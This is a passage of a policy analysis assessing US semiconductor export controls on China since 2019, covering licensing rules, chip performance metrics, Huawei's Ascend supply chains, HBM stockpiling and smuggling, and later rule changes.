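# US semiconductor export controls on China since 2019: have they worked?

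## What the controls restrict and how to judge them

Since May 2019 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced semiconductors, or chips, and of the machines, software and memory used to make them. The restrictions first applied only to Huawei, a telecoms and electronics maker. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the whole country, with an emphasis on chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In November 2026 it extended them to Chinese companies that rent such chips in other countries. The first Trump administration started the policy, the Biden administration built most of it, and the second Trump administration has tightened it in some ways and loosened it in others.

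China has kept building AI data centres under the controls. The dispute is over how much more it would have built without them, how much sooner, and which Chinese firms got the advanced chips.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip crosses several borders before anyone uses it, and US law applies to it differently at each stage. One example is the H100, which the California company Nvidia released in 2022 and which is still the usual standard of comparison for AI hardware. Nvidia designed it with specialised software for laying out circuits, a market that US firms such as Synopsys and Cadence lead. At this design stage, US law applies directly to American companies and American products.

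Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the leading foundry (a factory that makes chips other companies design). TSMC uses light to print the circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which work with 13.5-nanometre light and which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. For coarser layers it uses older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through water. ASML and Nikon of Japan both sell these. American and Japanese firms supply most of the other equipment, which deposits and etches thin films. The US government can order American toolmakers to stop selling to China. For the Dutch and Japanese machines it has relied heavily on negotiation, and it got less than it asked for. *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS of events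 up to late 2023, found the allied rules narrower than the American ones. It noted that Japan required licences for 23 types of technology but kept no blacklist of foreign companies, and that neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as a concern.

The finished piece of silicon, called a die, is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most HBM, and Micron of the United States makes most of the rest. TSMC joins die and memory into one package, again mainly in Taiwan. Since December 2024 US rules have covered both HBM and the equipment for advanced packaging. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the chips in machines, typically eight to a server, and the controls still apply to the chips once they are installed. The servers then go into data centres. *U.S. Export Controls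 and China* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, lists four US companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) as the top data centre operators worldwide. Until November 2026 the controls largely did not apply to a chip in a data centre outside China, whoever was using it over the network.

### Licences, lists and the long arm

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses and decides which sales need a licence, based on the destination and the buyer.

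How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials review applications. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in return for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried this out the next month without removing any licence requirement. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell chips of that class with a "presumption of denial". Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

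BIS also restricts sales to named buyers through its Entity List, which sets out foreign organisations to which exporters may sell listed goods only with a licence. BIS can still approve large sales to these organisations, so the common term "blacklist" overstates the restriction. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it approved exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, both listed, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. A listing also doesn't automatically cover a company's affiliates. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed organisations, but suspended the change within weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) continues the suspension to January 10, 2027. Some important firms were never listed. Changxin Memory Technologies,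 which leads China's effort to make HBM, could still buy American chipmaking equipment as of September 2025.

BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A chip designed by a Chinese firm and made by a Taiwanese foundry can fall under US law without ever entering the United States, because practically every advanced foundry uses American tools. The rule applies only if it covers the buyer or the type of chip. BIS aimed it at Huawei's suppliers in 2020, widened it to AI chips and supercomputers in 2022, and applied it to chipmaking equipment in 2024, with exemptions for countries whose own controls match US policy.

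Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to a Chinese company's offices anywhere in the world, a requirement BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement did not clearly cover renting chips to such a company.

### How to count a chip

BIS needs a number to decide which chips are too good to sell freely, and the main one is total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the regulatory formula:

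TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula includes the 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At peak the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from manipulating the measure by quoting speed on shorter numbers. The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the product is the same. If the product differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. It also disregards the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for data in which half the values are zero.

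Analysts who add up a country's computing power mostly use a related unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100 measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip with half the H100's 8-bit speed counts as 0.5. The unit allows Nvidia and Huawei chips to be counted in one total and makes regulatory thresholds easier to picture. For instance, the November 2026 rule applies to data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

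The H100-equivalent is based on arithmetic and leaves out memory speed. When an AI model writes an answer, the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. Nvidia's H20, a chip cut down for the Chinese market, counts for only about 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic. But its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is worth far more than 0.15 for answering users' questions (inference). Del Sozzo and colleagues similarly criticize the chip thresholds in force up to 2025 for omitting memory size and bandwidth. The January 2026 rule limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Neither TPP nor the H100-equivalent measures how well chips work together in large groups, how good their software is, or how often they break down. Totals in H100-equivalents are therefore best read as ceilings on what the hardware could do.

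### The main rules, 2019 to 2026

The entries up to September 2025 mostly follow the Congressional Research Service, and the last follows a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The right-hand column gives the direction of each change from a Chinese buyer's point of view.

| Date | Rule or decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
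| May 2019 | BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List | Tighter |
| May 2020 | BIS applies the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and widens it in August | Tighter |
| December 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List | Tighter |
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment sold to anyone in China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted for China | Tighter |
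| December 2024 | BIS controls HBM and more equipment, and lists 140 more organisations | Tighter |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | BIS licenses the H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for 15% of the proceeds | Looser |
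| September 2025 | BIS extends the Entity List to majority- and half-owned affiliates, then suspends this in November | Tighter, then suspended |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS moves chips of the H200's class to case-by-case review | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips used in data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access, adds licence requirements for five countries, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

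For six years, the US only tightened the controls. Since the spring of 2025 it has alternately tightened and loosened them, sometimes within a few months, so "the controls" refers to different rules depending on the quarter.

### What officials said they wanted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the best-known aim three weeks before the rules of October 2022. The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He named no level at which China had to stop and no date by which the policy should have succeeded. By his standard, any widening of the lead is a gain, however large the lead already is.

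Officials also gave a narrower, military reason. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says BIS presented the October 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. The two aims need quite different controls. An army can do a lot with a few hundred chips, while a national AI industry needs hundreds of thousands. CSIS noted that Chinese military institutions had bought H100s in small batches after the ban. Controls could therefore leave China's AI companies badly short of chips while its weapons designers still got roughly what they needed.

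The wording shifted under the second Trump administration. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted exports of the full range of American AI technology to countries that join an American "AI alliance". The rule of January 2026 still refers to maintaining US technological superiority, but its conditions set a lower standard. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, sales may not delay American orders, and the stated purpose is to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. A policy can meet this standard by keeping the United States ahead, even if it fails to achieve Sullivan's aim of being as far ahead as possible.

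The language partly hardened again in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) promises both to spread American technology around the world and to stop Chinese firms from getting round the controls by renting remote access. The old aim had persisted in Congress. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a protection for America's lead and said the most advanced chips were not for sale to China.

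*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes well the real disagreement behind the changes of wording. One camp, which includes the AI company Anthropic, wants to use America's advantage in computing power while it lasts, before AI systems begin to build their own successors. The other argues that tight controls push China towards self-reliance and that selling it chips keeps it dependent. Its most prominent voice has been Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026. The first camp would count a shipment of 100,000 H200s to Chinese buyers as a failure of policy, while the second would count it as a success.

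### Stopped, delayed or sorted

"Did it work?" is too blunt a question for a policy with this many aims. Three more exact verdicts are possible.

The controls *stopped* China from reaching a given level of technology or computing power if it would have reached that level without them and has been unable to while they have been in force. This is a demanding standard, and one working factory at that level is enough to show that it has not been met.

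The controls *delayed* something if China reached a given level of it, or will reach it, later than it would have without them. A shortfall in computing power can be converted into time. If China's computing power would have doubled every year, and the controls left it with a quarter of what it would have had, China is two doublings, or two years, behind. In general, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the computing power China would have had to what it has. This assumes that China's growth resumes at the old rate. If the controls slow the growth itself, the delay lengthens every year. Many defenders of the controls now argue only that they buy time. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that they do but denies that delay can secure lasting American leadership.

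The controls *sorted* the buildout if they determined which firms and uses got which chips, regardless of the total. A company on the Entity List might have to settle for Chinese processors while an unlisted rival buys from Nvidia. A firm with subsidiaries abroad might train its models in Malaysia while a university in China can't get the chips it needs. Sorting attracts less attention than the other two outcomes, partly because it doesn't show up in national totals. But it matters most for an aim such as keeping chips from the Chinese military.

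More than one of these verdicts can be true. Controls might stop one kind of machine, delay the chips that depend on it, and sort the chips that remain.

How restricted technology reached China also matters, because each route points to a different weakness in the policy. *Leaked* supply is controlled goods that reached Chinese users in breach of the rules, and the remedy is enforcement. *Held* supply is goods that buyers acquired before a rule barred them and kept afterwards. Enforcement can't prevent this, because the weakness is rulemaking that is slow or signalled well in advance. CSIS described a "shopping spree" by Chinese chipmakers, who legally bought Dutch and Japanese equipment in the months before those countries' rules took effect. *Allied-sourced* supply comes from firms in allied or partner economies such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and reducing it requires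 either diplomacy or extending the reach of US law. A separate category, *carve-outs*, covers sales and uses that the rules permit through a threshold, an exemption or a licence. Nvidia's H20 sales, which people sometimes call evasion, were a carve-out because the US government licensed them.

The categories can overlap. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei circumvented the foreign direct product rule by using design firms as intermediaries to have TSMC make dies for its Ascend AI chips. Those dies were leaked supply, because the rule barred TSMC from making them for Huawei without a licence, but they were also allied-sourced, because they came from a Taiwanese factory. Adding the totals for leaked and allied-sourced goods would therefore count them twice.

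### The China nobody can observe

Any judgment of whether the controls have worked compares China as it is with China as it would have been without them, which no one can observe. In its early assessment, CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China's chip industry "a hypothesis—nothing more". There is much more evidence now, but the same problem remains.

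According to the Congressional Research Service, direct sales of American chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.2 billion in 2024. These figures alone can't show whether the October 2022 rules worked. They omit American equipment sold through third countries, as well as Dutch and Japanese machines that Chinese factories may have bought instead. Some of the 2021 peak may also have been stockpiling by buyers who expected controls. The fall could mean that China got less equipment, or the same amount from other sellers, or the same amount earlier.

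China's own policies make the effects of the controls harder to isolate. Beijing set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, five years before the Huawei listing, so China's chip drive cannot simply be attributed to the controls. Beijing also restricts chip purchases. In 2025 its regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. A fall in Chinese imports of Nvidia chips may therefore result from US rules, Chinese rules, or both.

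Smuggling is hard to interpret because it responds to demand. A control that makes chips scarce in China raises their price, which makes smuggling more profitable. After the October 2023 rules, some Chinese online shops asked about three times Nvidia's price for the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Widespread smuggling is therefore evidence both that enforcement is weak and that the controls are making chips hard to get. No smuggling at all might mean either that enforcement was perfect or that Chinese buyers could get what they wanted legally.

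The US also adjusts its controls in response to events. BIS tightened its thresholds in 2023 after Nvidia had designed chips to fit just under the old ones. In July 2025 it dropped licence requirements on chip-design software, weeks after imposing them, when China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. Rules tend to tighten when evasion or Chinese progress becomes visible and to loosen when Beijing has something to bargain with. Chinese AI might therefore well appear to advance fastest when controls are strictest, but that correlation would prove very little about whether the controls helped or hindered it.

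Researchers can model the missing comparison, but only by making assumptions. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one that could legally go to China under the 2025 rules, and that permission to export the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. They state that the calculation assumes the controls are effective and that no one outside the controls' reach sells a comparable chip, so the ratios measure the rules as written.

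The compute gap is the ratio of the computing power available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms. Rhodium Group models a similar ratio, comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. Under a looser, deal-making approach by Washington, the modeled ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 if China fails to expand its own chip production and 3 to 1 if it succeeds. Under strict enforcement, the ratios are 17 to 1 and 5 to 1. An observer who measured a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030 therefore could not tell from it whether the United States had been strict and China had expanded production, or the United States had been lax and China had failed to expand. If Huang's camp is right that strict controls spur Chinese chip production, then enforcement and production are not independent either.

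There is little official data that might narrow the uncertainty. BIS used to publish annual reports on trade with China, but as of September 2025 it had issued none since 2022. In April 2026, almost seven years after the Huawei listing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on whether the semiconductor controls are effective, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026).

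## Huawei: the cut-off of 2019 and 2020 and the chips it built afterwards

### Why the 2019 listing left TSMC free

In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors. Generations of chipmaking technology are labelled in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. Both companies designed their own processors and paid TSMC to make them. HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, was also working on AI chips and released the first of its Ascend 910 line in 2019.

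BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the stated reason was that Huawei had sold technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions, then lied to officials and destroyed evidence. The broader security worry at the time was about 5G network equipment.

The listing applied to American goods, and to foreign goods only if controlled American content made up more than a set share of their value, generally a quarter. The processors that HiSilicon designed and TSMC made in Taiwan contained almost no American parts. HiSilicon used American software to design them and TSMC used American machines to make them, but neither brought them under US control under the 2019 rules, so TSMC could keep supplying Huawei. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx also kept selling Huawei many of the chips they made outside the United States. Industry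 sources told CSIS that American firms were losing sales mainly because Huawei was replacing their chips with HiSilicon's. In its first year, the listing therefore helped move orders from American chipmakers to TSMC.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department concluded that the listing had failed to achieve its goals. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by HiSilicon, so TSMC and other foreign foundries needed a licence to make them for Huawei. But BIS let foundries finish orders already in production and ship them until mid-September. Until August, Huawei could also buy chips that other companies had designed and made abroad. BIS then extended the rule to any chip made with US technology and sold to Huawei.

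Huawei used these months to stockpile chips, building a supply that CSIS calls enormous. To make it last, Huawei sold most of its consumer phone business, which became a separate company called Honor, and the part of its server business that used Intel processors. It then kept its remaining chips for network equipment and expensive phones.

### The damage, and the phone of 2023

Huawei's worldwide revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year, which would be 88% fewer. The drop somewhat overstates the loss to China's phone industry, because Huawei had sold Honor, which carried on under its new owners. But Huawei made that sale because it couldn't get enough chips.

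HiSilicon kept its engineering skill after it lost its manufacturer. It released its next advanced phone processor in 2023, and CSIS judged the design at least equal to the best Western designs of the 7-nanometre generation. HiSilicon had also put the 5G modem on the same die as the processor, which Apple did not expect to do for another three years.

Licences softened the cut-off. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved more than $100 billion in sales to Huawei and SMIC, including $61 billion to Huawei under 113 licences. A licence only permits a sale, so actual sales to Huawei may have been well below $61 billion. Qualcomm could sell it phone chips for 4G but not 5G, and Intel could sell it laptop processors, until the Commerce Department revoked those licences in May 2024. The licensing allowed large sales to a company that politicians routinely described as cut off, but it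 didn't cover the American chips that Huawei's best phones needed.

On August 29, 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre HiSilicon processor. SMIC had made the chip on older immersion DUV machines, reaching a level of technology that US restrictions on SMIC were specifically meant to prevent. The phone's memory came from the South Korean company SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the sanctions and was investigating. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely designed the processor with pirated American software.

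The controls interrupted Huawei's supply of advanced phone processors for about three years, from September 2020 until it got a domestic supply in 2023. The new chips were of the same generation as those it had been selling in 2018, while TSMC had been making 5-nanometre chips for other customers since 2020. Analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers expected it to sell 60 million phones in 2024, a quarter of its 2019 total.

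### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

By contrast, many of the dies in Huawei's AI chips still came from TSMC for several years. The Ascend 910B, released in 2022, has one large logic die (the die that does the arithmetic), and the later 910C joins two of them in one package. Huawei could not order the dies itself, so Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, ordered them from TSMC as if they were its own.

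The scheme came to light in 2024, when reverse engineering showed that dies TSMC had officially made for Sophgo matched those in Huawei's 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that TSMC maintained it had complied with all regulations, and that a US investigation could lead to fines of more than $1 billion.

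Estimates of the quantity have grown. In October 2024, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted thousands of wafers (the discs from which factories cut dies) and called this a relatively low volume beside SMIC's own production (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, 2024). Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million dies. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis had reversed its view. It put the total at more than 2.9 million dies and wrote that Ascend output would have been much lower without them (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). The research group Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million. If both figures are right, Huawei paid about $170 a die.

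Patel and colleagues expected this "die bank" to supply Huawei through 2024 and 2025 and run out around mid-2026. Their production figures make that plausible. They forecast 805,000 Ascends for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each, so that year's chips needed about 1.5 million dies. The 507,000 chips of 2024, mostly 910Bs, needed perhaps 500,000 to 750,000 more. Even if a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, the TSMC stock alone could have covered both years. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, which is why some of the stock remained in 2026.

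The leak was large enough to matter, because a single intermediary obtained enough dies from one foundry for about two years of output from China's leading AI chip designer.

### The memory that Samsung sold in December

An AI chip also needs HBM, which Huawei could mostly get without breaking the rules. BIS announced its control on HBM on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance from December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in that month alone. Samsung had memory to sell because it had won little business from Western makers of AI chips. Officials and the press had discussed the control for months before it was announced, and Chinese buyers had already been stocking up. Patel and colleagues put the total at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung.

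A 910C carries eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI's model assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks, and that one package in five fails. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. These used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would use up Huawei's share.

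BIS could have prevented most of this stockpiling by announcing the control on the day it took effect. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) recommends such short notice for future controls, though it notes that this makes it harder to get allies to agree. The recommendation seems right for any item that buyers can stockpile, given how much of Huawei's 2025 production depended on the December shipments.

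The control had another gap because it barred sales of separate HBM stacks but restricted packaged chips according to the computing power of their processors, regardless of the memory included. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis thought that exposure had stopped this particular trade.

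Smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) appears to have resumed, or never to have stopped. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news site The Information into how it works. A smuggler's design firm produces processors too weak for data centre use. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers and commuters carry them over the border in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp along the way.

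This trade falls between a carve-out and leaked supply, because the packages meet the rule's test as written but serve only to deliver memory that the rule was meant to keep out. Its scale is unknown. The Information relied on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes or seizures, a weakness that the site TechRadar pointed out. Epoch AI's estimate, which it calls highly speculative, is enough memory for about 80,000 of Huawei's newest chips in 2026. It is based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

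### CXMT's slow start

Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the main hope for replacing the Korean memory. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM*, from SemiAnalysis, describes it as the leading Chinese maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. According to AI Frontiers, as of February 2026 CXMT was making second-generation HBM comparable to what Korean companies first produced in 2016. It was reportedly skipping a step to develop a later generation, which would put it three to four years behind.

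Forecasts for its first year of real production differ widely. SemiAnalysis expected about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers' best guess was about 7 million stacks from all Chinese makers, enough for 600,000 chips, but it warned that the figure was very uncertain. The lower forecast now looks more accurate, since Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

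SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects CXMT's monthly starts of HBM wafers to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. CXMT can attempt this partly because BIS left it off the Entity List in December 2024. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. In May 2025, BIS was reportedly considering a listing again, but it did not list CXMT during the trade talks that followed. By one estimate, CXMT had meanwhile bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

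### How many Ascends, and from whose parts

All figures for Ascend output are outside estimates, and they have differed by more than a factor of two. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 910Bs, while SemiAnalysis estimates 507,000 Ascends of all types. Different groups' estimates for 2025 and 2026 are closer together.

| Year | Ascend chips | Source of the logic dies | Source of the memory |
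|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 (Patel and colleagues) | TSMC stock and SMIC | Mostly Samsung, some SK Hynix |
| 2025 | About 800,000 (Epoch AI) | TSMC stock and a growing supply from SMIC | Mostly stockpiled Samsung HBM, some smuggled |
| 2026 | About 1.5 million, a forecast (Epoch AI) | Mostly SMIC, with the last of the TSMC stock | About two thirds Chinese, the rest foreign |

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up dies and chips. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relays this plan and a target of 600,000 910C chips, which would use 1.2 million dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* adds that the projection included dies Huawei already had in stock. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 would require about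 3 million dies, at two per chip, almost double the number in Huawei's plan.

Memory now limits Huawei's output more than die production does. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but they expected Huawei to produce about 300,000 if it had only Chinese HBM. They also noted that in trade talks with Washington, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

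Their forecast that output would fall in 2026 was wrong, though, and the reason is instructive. Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. Epoch AI breaks down the year's production as follows:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller firm XMC |
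| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The total number of Ascends nearly doubles from 2025, but the number with HBM falls from about 800,000 to 750,000. All of the growth comes from the 950PR. The HBM control did restrict the supply of Ascends with HBM, but Huawei found a partial way round it.

Prices in China are consistent with this. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 in September. Memory is scarce everywhere, so the controls don't explain the whole increase. But Reuters' sources said that HBM on China's grey market typically cost several times what buyers elsewhere paid, and the controls are the obvious explanation for that difference. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of a unit of recent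 HBM had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

### The newest chips and who uses them

The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but handle different parts of an AI model's work. The 950PR is for reading a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but puts less strain on memory. The 950DT, which has faster memory, is for writing the answer and for training models. Epoch AI puts memory speed at 1.6 terabytes per second for the 950PR and 4 for the 950DT, which is due in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei calls the memory in both chips its proprietary HBM and doesn't say who makes it. Epoch AI infers from the speed and from a purported photograph that the 950PR's memory isn't HBM.

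Both 950 chips have weaker arithmetic performance than their predecessor, the 910C. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, compared with about three quarters for the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* pointed to this step backwards in Huawei's published roadmap and suggested that Chinese factories were struggling to make high-performing AI chips at scale. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres each, and many came from TSMC. The 950's measure about 400, probably because SMIC spoils fewer dies when they are small.

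Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its current large system joins 384, and a successor due in late 2026 will join up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The numbers aren't directly comparable because any two chips in the Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed, while distant chips in the largest Huawei system share connections that may be congested.

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward its next generation of AI chips. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the Ascend 960 will also come as two chips, with the training version three quarters earlier than planned, and that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand. The training version, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT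 с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Chinese suppliers apparently can't provide enough of this memory. Stan writes that Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. SK Hynix told The Information that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules.

The best-documented user is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Reuters reports that Huawei is its largest domestic supplier, ahead of Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. Most large Chinese developers seem to use Ascends to run models and to prefer Nvidia for training them. ByteDance and Tencent both described plans to do this, according to Blablová and Rahman. One exception is the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which reportedly trained a language model entirely on Chinese hardware by January 2024. But Epoch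 AI says that when the AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software, which developers describe as unstable and badly documented, is a large part of the problem.

### Two attempted repairs

BIS responded to the Sophgo affair in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule. Until then, a foundry could accept a customer's account of what a chip was for. The rule instead presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless the foundry or packaging company can show otherwise. This is easy if the designer is on a list of approved companies or has an authorised status. For other designers, the foundry needs evidence such as a low transistor count confirmed by a trusted packaging company.

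In November 2026, BIS narrowed these options in the same package as the rule on rented chips. According to Morrison Foerster, foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer lacks approved or authorised status, and which ways they lose depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

The original rule came after Huawei had received its dies, and it is being tightened when SMIC can make more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for. The tighter rule may still matter for other parts of Huawei's systems. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches from TSMC through shell companies, along with a data-centre processor made on a 5-nanometre process that no Chinese foundry offered. Each such order also leaves SMIC with more capacity for AI chips.

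The affiliates rule addresses a different weakness. The 2024 report by Patel and colleagues describes a network of chip factories and suppliers that Huawei controls, many of them missing from the Entity List. It estimates that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. That would make Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer, up from almost nothing in 2022. In one case, an unlisted startup called Pengjin was building its factory across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. Pengjin could import nearly all types of Western equipment as long as it claimed not to share them with PXW.

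The affiliates rule of September 2025 would have covered such companies automatically if listed organisations owned at least half of them. It was in force for about six weeks before the US government suspended it as part of trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security has extended the suspension once, and the rule will return on January 10, 2027 unless the bureau does so again.

Even if it had been in force, the rule would have left gaps. It depends on ownership, and Huawei could control a factory through a stake below the threshold or through friendly investors. Japan and the Netherlands also don't apply America's list of companies to their own toolmakers' sales, so an affiliate that lost its American suppliers could often have turned to Japanese or Dutch ones. But the rule would have ended the simplest way around the list, registering new companies faster than BIS can add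 them.

### Did the cut-off create a stronger rival?

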